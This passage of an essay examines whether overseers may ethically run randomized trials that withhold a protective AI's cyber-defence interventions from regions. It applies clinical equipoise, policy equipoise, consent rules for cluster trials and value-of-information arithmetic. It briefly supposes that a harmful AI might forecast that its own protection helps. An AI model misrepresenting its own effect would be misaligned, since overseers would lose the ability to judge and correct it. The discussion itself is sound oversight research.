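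3. A preference that rests on a hunch, or on evidence that wouldn't convince other experts, therefore creates no duty to prescribe the preferred treatment.
4. When experts disagree about A and B, a competent doctor could prescribe either.
5. A doctor may therefore let a lottery choose between them, even while preferring one.

Freedman considers a trial ethical only if experts disagree at the start and the trial has a reasonable prospect of resolving their disagreement. The disagreement also has to cover every arm. If all the experts thought that regions would do worst if a protective AI warned them but did not act, the overseers would have to drop the warnings-only arm, however much they could learn from it.

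The trial must be able to resolve the disagreement, which rules out a trial of catastrophes because that would take centuries. A quick trial of minor attacks could settle a dispute about catastrophes only if both sides had agreed beforehand that the rates of the two rise and fall together.

Equipoise requires disagreement among experts. Freedman gives the example of Laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy whose supporters put political pressure on researchers to test it. A trial would have been unethical because no experts supported the remedy. Likewise, public suspicion of a protective AI, or a rival government's complaints about it, would not justify switching it off unless some people who had studied the evidence shared the suspicion.

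### What the disagreement looks like

London, Kane and Kimmelman (2023), in *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise*, suggest representing disagreement among experts by plotting each expert's confidence that one treatment is better, from 0 to 100%. Randomizing people is compatible with concern for their welfare if at least a "reasonable minority" of informed experts falls on each side of 50%, because everyone in the trial then gets an option that some competent experts would have recommended.

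Whether the trial is also worth running depends on the shape of the plot. The table applies their analysis to a protective AI.

| Experts' confidence that regions are safer without the AI | Is a trial worth running? |
|---|---|
| All near 50%, because good evidence shows little difference | No, since it would probably change nothing |
| All near 50%, because nobody knows enough to judge | Not yet, since cheaper research could shift opinion |
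| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | Perhaps, but one trial may not convince people who read the evidence so differently |
| Two opposed camps | Yes, though each camp may resist an unwelcome result |
| Most lean towards the AI, and a few strongly oppose it | Yes, and this is usually the best time |

The second row may be the most realistic for a new protective AI. If so, the overseers should study its accidental outages and run simulations before they withhold any interventions on purpose.

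Waiting too long to run a trial is also a mistake. London and colleagues give the example of tolbutamide, a widely used drug for pre-diabetes. When a well-run trial found it ineffective and possibly harmful in 1970, many doctors already believed in it and weren't persuaded. London and colleagues suggest that earlier trials might have avoided years of controversy. Engineers who had built their careers around a protective AI might be just as hard to persuade, so the best time for a trial is when the first well-informed critics appear.

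London and colleagues leave open how large a reasonable minority has to be. Their plot also doesn't show how much each expert thinks is at stake. Suppose eight of ten experts think regions would be slightly safer without the AI, and the other two fear a blackout that kills thousands. The plot would show eight points on one side and two on the other, but not that the two fear a far worse outcome. Equipoise therefore can't replace a separate judgment about how much harm a trial could do.

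### Governments instead of doctors

The overseers of a protective AI aren't doctors and have no patients, so the first step of Freedman's argument doesn't apply to them. For the argument to work here, someone else must owe people a certain standard of protection.

MacKay (2018), in *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* (randomized controlled trials), argues that governments owe their residents certain outcomes as a matter of justice, such as personal security, health care and education. For each outcome, MacKay says, a government should adopt the best proven policy that is also "attainable and sustainable". Such a policy respects people's rights, and the government could maintain it long term if it raised and distributed its money justly.

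MacKay's principle of policy equipoise follows from this duty. A government may run or authorize a trial of such policies only if every arm is in equipoise with the best proven attainable policy or better than it. Researchers who work with a government's money or permission act as its agents, so the principle applies to them too, even if the government would let them ignore it.

Suppose the best proven defence for a region is a team of engineers with conventional security software. The overseers couldn't leave any region with no defence, because everyone knows that would be worse. They could compare regions that had the engineers and the AI with regions that had only the engineers, provided experts disagreed about whether the AI helped. If earlier trials had shown that the AI halved serious attacks, and the region could afford it, the AI would be part of the best proven defence and switching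 it off would break the rule.

MacKay (2020) later relaxed the principle in *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization*, treating equipoise as one way to justify a lottery but not the only one. Any lottery must still be consistent with what the government owes everyone, inside or outside the trial. MacKay's examples of what governments arguably owe all residents equally include a minimum level of personal security. A trial that pushed some regions below that minimum would be wrong even if it produced valuable knowledge.

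MacKay's principle wouldn't directly apply to a private company that ran a protective AI without any government's authority. Picchio (2025), in *What role should equipoise play in experimental development economics?*, traces governments' special duties to their power to coerce people, which charities and companies mostly lack. But a protective AI that could close a laboratory or disable someone's computers would have much of that power, so whoever controlled it would seem to owe people nearly what a government owes them.

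### Homebase and AZT

MacKay tests the principle on Homebase, a New York City programme that helps households at risk of homelessness with rent arrears, legal referrals and finding work. Between June and September 2010, researchers randomly assigned 208 households to receive this help and 207 to go without it. Critics objected that the city was denying people a programme that worked.

They had some evidence from an earlier comparison without random assignment, in which shelter use had grown more slowly in six districts with Homebase than in six similar districts without it. More than 90% of the households that Homebase helped had also stayed out of shelters for a year, but this is weak evidence by itself because many of them might have kept their homes anyway.

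MacKay argues that the trial wronged the households that went without Homebase if the programme clearly worked and the city could have afforded it for everyone eligible if it had shared out its money justly. In that case, the trial also had little value, because the city already knew enough to expand the programme. But if experts could reasonably doubt that Homebase was better than nothing, or the city couldn't have afforded it for everyone even then, the trial didn't violate policy equipoise. MacKay doesn't decide which was the case.

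Homebase was already turning away about 1,500 households a year for lack of money, while helping 5,500. The lottery changed which households went without help, but not how many. A protective AI that could cover all 200 regions would have no such shortage, so any region left unprotected would be unprotected because of the trial. A lottery would be easier to defend while overseers were still introducing the AI and could reach only some of the regions each year.

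The second case concerns AZT, a drug that reduces the chance of a pregnant woman passing HIV to her child. In the mid-1990s, doctors in rich countries already gave a proven course as standard care. Researchers in several low-income countries randomly assigned women to a cheaper, simpler course or to a placebo. Critics argued that this violated clinical equipoise because experts knew the full course was better than a placebo. MacKay cites *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World* (Angell, 1997) as an example of this criticism.

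The dispute was largely about whether the researchers should have compared the placebo with the care women received in rich countries, the care these women would have received without the trial, or the care their own governments ought to have provided. Under policy equipoise, the last comparison matters. The trial wronged women on the placebo if their government could have sustained the full course with a just budget, but otherwise they got no less than it owed them.

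MacKay allows an exception for governments that fall short of what they owe. Researchers may test a policy worse than the best attainable one if they can't get good evidence any other way, people are unlikely to get the best policy soon, and the government will probably adopt the tested policy if it works. But researchers may not give anyone in the trial something that experts know is worse than what people get outside it. The placebo met this last condition if the women would otherwise have had no AZT. Switching off a protective AI that was already working well would not meet it, because the unprotected regions would be worse off than without the trial.

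### The case against equipoise

Some critics think that equipoise is the wrong test even in medicine. In *A critique of clinical equipoise* (2003), Miller and Brody argue that research and treatment are different activities with different ethics, and that researchers should abandon equipoise. In *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (2007), they add that equipoise treats two separate principles as one: that a trial needs an open question, which nobody disputes, and that no participant may receive a treatment that experts know is inferior.

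A trial can satisfy the first principle and break the second. Suppose researchers don't know whether a new antidepressant works better than a placebo. The question is open and worth answering, but patients on the placebo go without existing drugs that work. Miller and Brody think such a trial can be ethical if the risks are small enough.

Miller and Brody also point out that a good doctor judges what suits each patient, and wouldn't choose a treatment by tossing a coin or hand over a pill without knowing what was in it. A randomized trial therefore isn't ordinary care, even if every patient in it gets a respectable treatment. Researchers sometimes infect healthy volunteers to study a disease, which a doctor treating patients would never do. Miller and Brody accept these studies if they have scientific merit, a review board's approval, careful monitoring and the volunteers' informed consent.

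They would replace equipoise with a test of whether a study exploits its participants. Research imposes risks on a few people to benefit many others later, so it needs firm limits on what researchers may do to those few. A study with no scientific value automatically fails this test, but even great value can't excuse an otherwise unacceptable risk.

If Miller and Brody are right, overseers could sometimes withhold a protection that everyone agreed was useful. For example, they might stop the AI for a week from blocking nuisance attacks on public websites, to learn whether blocking makes attackers more persistent. However, Miller and Brody's examples involve volunteers who agreed individually, and infections that either clear up by themselves or respond to drugs. A trial without equipoise depends more on consent, which is hard to get from a whole region.

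*Rehabilitating Equipoise* (Miller and Weijer, 2003) defends a limited role for equipoise. In their view, Fried's version protects the individual doctor's duty to a patient, while Freedman's gives review boards a standard for approving a trial on society's behalf. A protective AI's overseers would need a standard like Freedman's. Miller and Brody's objection is also weaker against policy equipoise than against the medical version, because MacKay doesn't rely on doctors' duties.

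### Does policy have an equivalent?

Another objection is that policy trials are too unlike medical ones for equipoise to make sense. Picchio describes three difficulties, using trials in poor countries. Economists owe their subjects no duty of care, so they don't face the doctor's dilemma that equipoise was supposed to solve. They also often test things that are plainly good for people, such as cash or mosquito nets, and it would be absurd for them to claim uncertainty about that. Finally, many economists doubt that randomized trials can settle questions of policy, because a result from one place may not hold in another, and a trial can't resolve a disagreement among experts who don't accept the method.

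Picchio nevertheless defends policy equipoise. In an experiment that began in 2007, the economists Cohen and Dupas varied the price of insecticide-treated nets at 20 Kenyan prenatal clinics. Everyone knew that the nets prevented malaria, but experts disagreed about whether to give them away. Among economists, Jeffrey Sachs thought that more people would use nets if they were free, while William Easterly thought that people might value a net more if they had paid something for it. In the experiment, more women got and used nets when they were free, and the Kenyan government later made them free for pregnant women. Picchio concludes that assigning prices by lottery treated the women fairly because experts had disagreed about the best policy.

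This argument works well for the 16 clinics that offered nets free or at a large discount. It is less convincing for the four control clinics, which didn't have the heavily subsidized nets. Sachs and Easterly disagreed about whether to charge a small price, so their dispute doesn't show that any expert favoured leaving women without the subsidy. A trial of a protective AI could make the same mistake. If experts disagreed only about whether the AI should act forcefully or gently, that would justify comparing the two approaches, but not switching protection off.

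Picchio adds Freedman's requirement that the trial should be able to change experts' minds. The overseers could check this by asking the experts in advance which results would change their minds. If those who trust the AI said that no result from minor attacks would affect their view, their disagreement couldn't justify a trial of minor attacks.

Some disagreements are about values, so more data wouldn't settle them. Suppose protection cuts minor attacks from 10 to 5 per region per year but raises serious ones from 0.1 to 0.2. Two experts could accept all four figures and still disagree about whether the AI does more good than harm, because one gives more weight to the minor attacks and the other to the serious ones. Others might object to the surveillance that protection requires.

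MacKay acknowledges that people reasonably disagree about what governments owe them, and tentatively suggests that researchers in a legitimate democracy could look to the constitution, statutes and court decisions, and to international agreements for global questions. But laws written before protective AIs existed may give little guidance on how many minor attacks are as bad as one serious one. An accountable body such as a legislature would have to decide before the trial which outcomes count and how much weight each gets. The experts would then disagree only about what the AI does.

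### When the AI is one of the experts

Equipoise depends on what informed experts think, but a protective AI may know more about attacks than any of them. It might forecast that serious attacks will double wherever the overseers withhold its protection. If its opinion decided whether equipoise exists, no trial could begin, even if the AI were harmful.

Freedman argues that a preference has no ethical weight, "however powerful" it is, unless it rests on public evidence that convinces the expert community. This suggests that the AI's confidence in its forecast would by itself count for as little as a brilliant doctor's hunch. But if the AI showed that intruders had already hidden malicious software in a region's pumping stations, and engineers found it, that public evidence would end equipoise for that region, and the overseers should leave its protection on.

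A general forecast that protection helps is harder to check. Its value as evidence depends on whether a harmful AI would make the same forecast. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI's protection helps and a 50% chance that it does harm. A helpful AI would forecast that its protection helps 99% of the time. If a harmful AI would forecast the same, the forecast gives the expert no reason to change those odds.

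| How often a harmful AI would also forecast that its protection helps | Expert's confidence that protection helps, after hearing this forecast |
|---|---|
| 95% | 51% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 10% | 91% |

The first row is realistic even for an honest AI. If it learned about attacks from its own logs, which look the same whether its actions halve attacks or double them, it could sincerely believe that it was helping in either case. A forecast that it helps would then barely change the expert's view. But in the first row, a harmful AI forecasts harm 5% of the time and a helpful one 1%, so a forecast of harm would raise the expert's confidence that the protection did harm to 83%.

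A good record on forecasts that people can check would make the AI's other forecasts more credible. In regions where the AI watches without acting, the overseers can compare the number of attacks it predicted with the number that occurred. A small trial that withholds protection only against minor attacks could therefore show how far to trust the AI's forecasts before anyone considers withholding more important protections. The trial would be weaker evidence about its forecasts of catastrophes, because the AI would have no track record on those.

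The overseers also have to choose the experts. Picchio notes that medicine hasn't solved the problem of deciding who belongs to the expert community either. For a protective AI, the community should probably include people who study attackers, people who run power and water systems, and statisticians. The AI's developers should have a say because they know it best, but they also have a stake in the answer.

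Counting how many experts hold each view could be misleading if they all rely on the same source. Fifty analysts who learn about attacks only from the AI's reports would probably all agree with it, but their agreement would add little evidence beyond the AI's own opinion. The same is true of other AI systems trained on its records. The overseers should look for people who have their own evidence, such as engineers who have defended networks without the AI, and ask for their views before showing them the AI's forecast.

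If the AI has correctly foreseen a danger that no human can yet understand, people who insist on public evidence will withhold protection and suffer the harm. Freedman could accept a similar risk in medicine because one doctor's unexplained preference is seldom much better than a colleague's. That reasoning becomes less persuasive as an AI builds a longer record of checked forecasts that beat the experts'.

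### Can a region consent for its residents?

The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) is the main guidance on consent when researchers randomize whole groups. It addresses health research, and several of its 15 recommendations would be hard to satisfy in a trial of a protective AI.

Under the Statement, people count as research participants if researchers directly target them by changing their environment. That seems to include residents of a region where the overseers switch off the AI's protection. Researchers must get each participant's informed consent unless an ethics committee waives the requirement. The committee may do so only if the study wouldn't be feasible otherwise and poses no more than minimal risk.

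Asking every resident of 200 regions would be unfeasible, and one person's refusal would have little effect, since the AI can't protect a single house from a regional blackout. Whether the risk is minimal depends on what the overseers withhold. A committee might waive consent for a trial that exposed public websites to brief attacks, but under the Statement, a trial that exposed people to serious attacks on their water supply couldn't go ahead without everyone's consent.

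A regional government could not solve this by consenting for its residents. Weijer and colleagues call people who speak for a group "gatekeepers". They say researchers should ask a gatekeeper with legitimate authority for permission to enrol the group, but this permission doesn't replace the consent of its members. *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials*, one of the papers behind the Statement, likewise argues for limiting gatekeepers' role in protecting individuals. In *Researchers' perceptions of ethical challenges in cluster randomized trials*, experienced researchers also reported trouble identifying who could legitimately give permission for a municipality or a social group.

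Researchers sometimes settle for a gatekeeper's permission instead of asking each participant. *Cluster-Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* describes a trial that assigned 117 American surgical training programmes to standard or more flexible rules on working hours. The programme directors agreed to take part, but nobody asked the trainee surgeons, because everyone in a programme had to follow the same schedule and the researchers considered the risk minimal. A protective AI's overseers could also argue that everyone in a group has to be treated the same way, but they often couldn't argue that the risk is minimal.

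Governments have an authority that hospital managers lack. MacKay's 2018 article notes that some scholars think governments may test policies without individual consent because they may already change policies without it. US federal rules exempt some research on public service programmes from the consent requirement. An elected regional government could presumably decide to stop using a protective AI, so it may seem odd that it couldn't agree to withhold the AI's interventions at random.

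A government that gives up the AI is supposed to do so for its residents' good, whereas a government that joins a trial partly serves people elsewhere who will use the results. Equipoise narrows this gap. If informed experts disagree about whether the region is safer without the AI, the government can enter the lottery without knowingly sacrificing its residents, but it can't if they agree that the AI helps. The Statement supports a similar conclusion for a different reason. It says that a trial must not deprive people in a control group of effective programmes they would otherwise have had.

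Equipoise about the average resident may not extend to everyone. A patient on a ventilator at home has much more to lose in a blackout than a neighbour. Weijer and colleagues ask researchers to consider extra protection for vulnerable people, so the overseers might keep the AI's protection on for hospitals and give home ventilator patients backup power. Weijer and colleagues also recommend consulting the group about the trial's design. This could include a referendum, but if 60% voted in favour, the other 40% would still face a risk they had rejected.

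The terms of the offer matter too. Households that declined to join the Homebase trial couldn't get the programme's help during enrolment. A region offered the same terms would have to enter the lottery to have any chance of protection, so it would be hard to call its agreement free. Paying a region to go without protection creates a different problem, because the government receives the money while its residents bear the risk.

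The Ottawa Statement is due for revision. Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues (2025), in *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement*, reviewed 53 publications that discussed it and found 24 gaps. They described an update as forthcoming, but none appears to have come out yet. One open question is whether researchers may use a stepped wedge once evidence has built up that a treatment works. *Identifying ethical issues in stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* also warns that guidance on that design may be lacking. The debate mostly concerns trials that delay a benefit, so even an updated Statement may offer little guidance on removing protection in steps.

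### People outside the region

Suppose a region of one million people agrees to go without protection, but its power station also supplies three million people in neighbouring regions. Even if every resident consented, they would be only a quarter of the people who could lose electricity.

The Statement offers these outsiders little protection. Weijer and colleagues recognize that a trial can affect people far from it, but they limit participants' safeguards to the people it affects most directly. The neighbours might not qualify, since the overseers didn't target them or collect data about them. This limit is reasonable for a typical health trial, such as an anti-smoking campaign whose advertisements visitors also see, but much less reasonable when a visitor's hospital could lose power.

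The overseers could treat regions that share a power grid as one cluster and ask all their governments for permission. They could also withhold only protections whose failure would not affect other regions. Neither approach works if an attack could spread across the world, because it would take every government to speak for everyone at risk, and some of the people harmed might not have been born yet.

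However, leaving the AI on also exposes outsiders to risks they never accepted. If its actions provoke attackers who then strike in other regions, people there are already being harmed. Outsiders can therefore have grounds to demand a trial as well as to object to one, and their own experts may disagree about which grounds are stronger.

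## Which protections could be withheld when the loss might be catastrophic?

Overseers could reasonably withhold protection against attacks that do only local damage, which engineers can repair. They couldn't justify exposing regions to catastrophe to measure how often catastrophes occur, because a trial of practical size would record too few to reveal anything. Whether they could withhold protection against serious attacks depends on how quickly they could restore it and on whether any result would change their decision about the AI.

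### When withholding is the safer choice

Equipoise concerns which arm of a trial is better, but overseers who face a possible catastrophe also need to know how much better or worse each arm might be. Suppose protection either halves the catastrophe rate, from 0.001 per region-year to 0.0005, or doubles it to 0.002. If p is the chance that it doubles the rate, then:

expected rate with protection = 0.002p + 0.0005(1 − p)

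This is higher than the unprotected rate of 0.001 whenever p is more than one third.

| Chance that protection doubles the rate | Catastrophes expected in 1,000 region-years with protection | Without protection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.65 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 1 |
| 33% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1 |

If the AI were equally likely to double the number of catastrophes or halve it, the overseers would do better to switch it off everywhere, because doubling adds twice as many catastrophes as halving removes. In a trial, the protected regions would then be the ones taking the extra risk.

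If protection multiplies the rate by b when it helps and by h when it does harm, the break-even chance of harm is (1 − b)/(h − b).

| If protection helps | If protection does harm | Break-even chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Halves catastrophes | Doubles them | 33% |
| Prevents 90% of them | Doubles them | 47% |
| Prevents 90% of them | Adds 10% | 90% |
| Halves them | Multiplies them by ten | 5% |

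In the third row, overseers should leave the protection on even if they are 80% sure it does harm, because the harm would be slight and the possible benefit large. In the last row, a 6% chance of harm would justify switching that row's protection off.

### What a year without protection would reveal

If the overseers withheld all protection from 100 regions for a year, those regions would have 0.1 catastrophes on average. Suppose the overseers initially believe there is a 20% chance that protection doubles the rate of catastrophes and an 80% chance that it halves it. About 84% of the time, neither those regions nor 100 protected ones would have a catastrophe, and the overseers' estimate of the chance that protection doubles the rate would fall only from 20% to 18%.

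A catastrophe in a protected region would raise the 20% to 46%, enough to justify switching the AI off, but the overseers would have seen it even if they had withheld nothing. A catastrophe in an unprotected region would be evidence only of how dangerous life is without the AI, and 100 region-years are far too few to measure that.

A trial that reveals so little is hard to justify, because codes of research ethics allow researchers to put people at risk only for the sake of something valuable. *Solidarity and the ethics of exposing others to risk in medical research* traces this requirement from the Nuremberg Code to current British guidance, and reports a consensus among scholars that research on people must have social value. A trial that can't help answer its question has no such value, however important the question is. *The proportion of randomized controlled trials that inform clinical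 practice* adds that trials like this may do harm by misleading volunteers about the benefits and drawing them away from better studies.

Sources disagree about whether a small trial is better than none. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a commentary by Fretheim asked whether some trial evidence must surely be better than none. *Much ado about something* replies that "nothing" is often the better choice, and gives DANMASK-19, a trial of face masks, as an example of an uninformative trial. *Current sample size conventions* rejects the idea that a study with less than 80% power is unethical. It argues that each extra participant usually adds less knowledge than the one before, so a larger study produces less value relative to the burden it imposes.

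That argument is a good defence of running a trial of minor attacks with 60% power instead of 80%. It doesn't support a trial of catastrophes, because we would learn almost nothing from the first hundred region-years.

### The case against exposing anyone

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that nearly all the mathematical theory of learning by experiment assumes that errors are recoverable, so a computer program can try every option and make up for early mistakes with later gains. They study a program that can either act, at the risk of unlimited loss, or abstain. They prove that a program that always acts in the first round can face an infinite expected loss, and they recommend inaction when the evidence is insufficient. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which can't make up for a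 crash by driving well afterwards.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider an AI that explores enough to guarantee that it will eventually act as well as possible in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an AI has to keep trying everything. They prove that, unless it finds a way to get almost the maximum reward forever, it will end up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer cause its own destruction.

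A trial of limited length carries much less risk, so the theorem doesn't imply that it would end in disaster. The theorem is more relevant to a policy of retesting every protection indefinitely. If each trial had a 1% chance of causing an unrecoverable catastrophe, 100 trials would have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

The harm could also reach people who never agreed to the trial. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* notes that most research regulations don't address risks to third parties, although some writers argue that researchers should deal with any they can identify and prevent. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki requires appropriate compensation and treatment for participants harmed by research, but after a worldwide catastrophe, there might be nobody left to pay or receive compensation, or to use the trial's findings.

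### The case for withholding

Leaving an untested AI in charge is also risky. Liaw and Plaut's advice works because their program has a safe default: it can abstain, which always yields exactly zero. A region has no such default, because catastrophes can happen with or without the AI. They also mention a problem in which one option is unboundedly good and the other unboundedly bad, and the program can only guess between them because nothing distinguishes them in advance.

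It isn't clear which choice counts as inaction. If inaction means that the AI doesn't act, Liaw and Plaut's advice favours switching the AI off until there is evidence that it is safe. If it means leaving things as they are, the advice favours keeping the AI on. The first reading is more convincing in a region that managed for decades without the AI and still employs the engineers who protected it before, and the second is more convincing where those engineers left 15 years ago.

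Overseers who never withhold protection get no direct evidence of what would happen without it, just as a program that abstains in Liaw and Plaut's model learns nothing about what would have happened if it had acted. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a program avoids dangerous experiments by consulting a mentor who already knows what to do. Overseers could consult engineers who have defended networks without the AI, but the engineers' experience may be out of date if attackers have changed their behaviour since the AI arrived.

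If protection doubles the catastrophe rate, it causes 0.2 extra catastrophes a year across the 200 regions until someone finds out. If it halves the rate, withholding it from 100 regions for a year causes 0.05 extra. A year's delay in discovering a harmful AI would therefore cause four times as many extra catastrophes as a year-long trial of a helpful one. This favours a trial only if the trial would expose a harmful AI, so the overseers would need to count events that happen more often than catastrophes.

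Delay can also make an AI harder to remove. Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020) warn in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* that harmful medical practices are difficult to eliminate once doctors have adopted them. They write that while research on a promising treatment continues, a health authority can pay for everyone to have it or only for patients enrolled in the research. The second option avoids investments that would be wasted if the treatment failed, but other patients go without it in the meantime. For a protective AI, the second option would mean introducing it only in the regions chosen for a trial, while the others kept their engineers and backup systems.

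### Could any result change the decision?

Value-of-information analysis is a way to weigh these arguments. Fenwick and colleagues explain that decision makers who care only about the average outcome should choose whichever option looks best on current evidence, however uncertain that evidence is. Uncertainty matters to the separate decision of whether to gather more evidence first. Research is valuable to the extent that it could lead to a better choice.

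Suppose the overseers must decide whether to keep the AI on in all 200 regions for the next ten years, a total of 2,000 region-years. They again think there is a 20% chance that it doubles catastrophes and an 80% chance that it halves them. They expect 2 catastrophes with the AI off. With it on, they expect 4 if it is harmful and 1 if it is helpful, or 1.6 on average, so they should keep it on.

If they knew for certain whether the AI was harmful or helpful, they would switch off a harmful one and keep a helpful one. The expected number of catastrophes would fall from 1.6 to 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. This reduction of 0.4 is the expected value of perfect information, and no trial could be worth more.

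Real trials give imperfect information. The accuracy of a trial of lesser attacks is the chance that its result matches the direction of the AI's true effect on catastrophes.

| Trial | Accuracy | Catastrophes avoided by a better decision | Extra catastrophes during the trial | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold protection only against minor attacks | 60% | 0 | About 0 | 0 |
| The same, if minor attacks are a better guide | 80% | 0.16 | About 0 | 0.16 |
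| Withhold all protection from 100 regions for 2.35 years and count serious attacks | 90% | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The first trial is worthless because no result would change the decision. If it suggested that the AI was harmful, the overseers would raise their estimate of the chance that it is harmful from 20% to 27%, still below the break-even point of one third. In the second row, the same result would raise the estimate to 50%, and they would switch the AI off. Before that trial, there is a 16% chance that they will switch it off correctly, which would prevent 2 catastrophes, and a 16% chance that they will do so mistakenly, which would lead to 1 more. These two trials add almost no risk of catastrophe if the AI still steps in when a minor attack begins to escalate.

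Fenwick and colleagues call the last column the expected net benefit of sampling. They subtract what participants lose by taking part and the cost of the research. The most dangerous of the three trials ranks highest on this measure.

That conclusion is fragile because the accuracies are guesses. Nobody has observed how a protective AI's effect on lesser attacks relates to its effect on catastrophes. The conclusion also depends on the overseers' initial estimate. Overseers who initially put the chance of harm at 5% would raise it only to 32% after an unfavourable result from the third trial, so they would keep the AI on either way and gain nothing from the trial.

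The calculation also lets gains after the trial make up for losses during it, the assumption Liaw and Plaut criticize. That may be reasonable for a regional blackout from which a country can recover, but not for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to benefit. Even in a blackout, the unprotected regions would bear the losses while everyone shared the gains.

### Withholding less as the stakes rise

Overseers can withhold some interventions and keep the rest. Stripe's software, for example, gave each payment a fraud score and blocked those that scored above 50. In 2018, Manapat described the simplest way to check the software, which was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked and see which were fraudulent. Each payment let through represented 20 that the software would have blocked, so analysts gave it a weight of 20.

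In Manapat's invented example, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50. Stripe lets 5,000 of them through and 4,000 turn out to be fraud, which suggests that about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below 50 and go through as usual. The software therefore identified about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

Statisticians call this method inverse-probability weighting, because each weight is 1 divided by the probability of letting that payment through. The probability can vary by payment. Manapat recommends letting through many payments that score just above 50, where the software is least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those that score 100. A company could set a budget for the fraud it allows on purpose, such as $10,000 a month, and spend most of it on the doubtful cases.

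Overseers should be less likely to withhold a protective AI's interventions as the possible damage rises. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) discusses a method in which a lender gives experimental loans most often to the applicants its model rates lowest, because it would otherwise learn nothing about them. These applicants bear more of the burden of the experiment, since many may be unable to repay. Overseers who followed the same rule would do almost the reverse of what they should, withholding protection most often where the AI predicted the greatest danger.

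Lower probabilities of withholding make the estimates less reliable. Suppose the AI blocks 10,000 attacks of one kind in a year, and 200 of them would have caused damage. The overseers don't know it is 200 and try to estimate the number by withholding some blocks at random.

| Chance of withholding each block | Weight | Damaging attacks let through, on average | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
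| 1 in 5 | 5 | 40 | 28 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 2 | 141 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 447 |
| Never | None | 0 | No estimate |

In the third row, there is an 82% chance that no damaging attack gets through, in which case the estimate is zero. If one does, the estimate is 1,000. Stripe had the same problem when it tracked its software's performance over the previous 90 days. The figures changed sharply whenever a single payment with a very large weight entered or left that window.

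The last row has no estimate because weighting the observed cases cannot make up for cases that nobody observed. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) makes this point about hospitals, where the method fails if staff intervene whenever a patient's risk passes a fixed threshold.

Manapat also warns that the weights are valid only if the cases are independent. A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, so Stripe should allow or block all ten attempts together. A protective AI's overseers would likewise randomize whole regions, and could randomize each class of protection separately.

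| Protection | Regions that go without it | What the overseers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking brief attacks on public websites | 100 of 200 | Whether it doubles minor attacks, in about two weeks |
| Blocking break-ins that could cut off power for a few hours | 10 of 200 | Whether it doubles serious attacks, in about nine years |
| Blocking attacks that could destroy a power grid, or stopping a laboratory from making a dangerous virus | None | Nothing directly |

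Meta already does something similar on Facebook and Instagram. To measure how well its moderation works, it leaves a small share of rule-breaking posts up for up to seven days. It never delays action on severe violations such as images of child exploitation.

For the protections in the last row, the overseers could still compare a stronger intervention with a weaker one. If engineers were confident that both would stop the attack, nobody would go unprotected, but the overseers wouldn't learn whether the weaker intervention also provoked attacks.

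### Restoring protection in time

A test at TikTok had few of these limits. Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges* (2026) describes a feature that interrupted long runs of distressing videos. When TikTok introduced the feature in early 2022, it withheld it from about 10% of its American users, an estimated 15 million people, without telling them. It wanted to know whether the feature affected how much people used the app. A 16-year-old in the group without the feature died by suicide 24 days after TikTok assigned him to that group. An internal review in 2023 linked the harmful videos he had seen to the missing protection, though this doesn't establish that the test caused his death. TikTok then recommended using much smaller groups for shorter periods.

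*TikTok accused by New York AG of secretly testing safety features* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that TikTok denies making anyone less safe, because users in such tests may keep the original version of the app. Overseers who switched off a working AI couldn't make that argument, because they would be taking away protection that people already had.

*Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials* counts it as an avoidable harm to enrol more people than a trial needs to answer its question. Limiting the number exposed isn't enough by itself, though. The overseers must also be able to end the exposure before the damage becomes permanent:

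time to notice + time to decide + time to restore protection < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose an intruder needs at least six hours inside a power company's network to damage its transformers. If monitors notice within 30 minutes, an officer on duty decides within 10 and the AI is back at work in 5, the overseers have more than five hours to spare. If malicious software could wipe the control system in three minutes, the same 45-minute response would come far too late, so the overseers shouldn't withhold that protection. They should use the shortest time an attacker might need, not the average, and rehearse the override before the trial begins. They also shouldn't withhold protection against a virus that has already escaped from a laboratory, however fast the override is.

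Applied strictly, this rule would prevent the overseers from withholding almost any protection, because even a short power cut can kill someone. They would have to accept some risk even after giving home ventilator patients backup power.

An independent monitoring board should have the power to restore protection without the agreement of the overseers or the AI's developers. It should analyze each type of region separately, because the extra deaths in the kidney-alert trial were not visible in the pooled figures. It also needs stopping boundaries, which are rules set in advance for how strong the evidence must be to end the trial. If the board checked the results five times and stopped whenever the p-value was below 0.05, it would raise a false alarm 14% of the time when protection had no effect. Requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each check would lower this to 5%.

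The board can accept weaker evidence for restoring protection than for declaring the AI harmful, because restoring it by mistake only returns the regions to where they were before the trial. For example, it might restore protection if at least nine of the first ten serious attacks hit unprotected regions. With 100 regions in each arm, that would happen 1% of the time if protection made no difference, 10% if it halved serious attacks and 77% if it prevented nine in ten. The rule would often restore a vital protection, but it would usually fail to restore a moderately useful one.

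The overseers should count every use of the override as an outcome and include an estimate of the damage it prevented. Otherwise overrides, like the exceptions in Melbourne, would make withholding protection look safer than it was.

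## What if the AI or its adversaries react to the trial?

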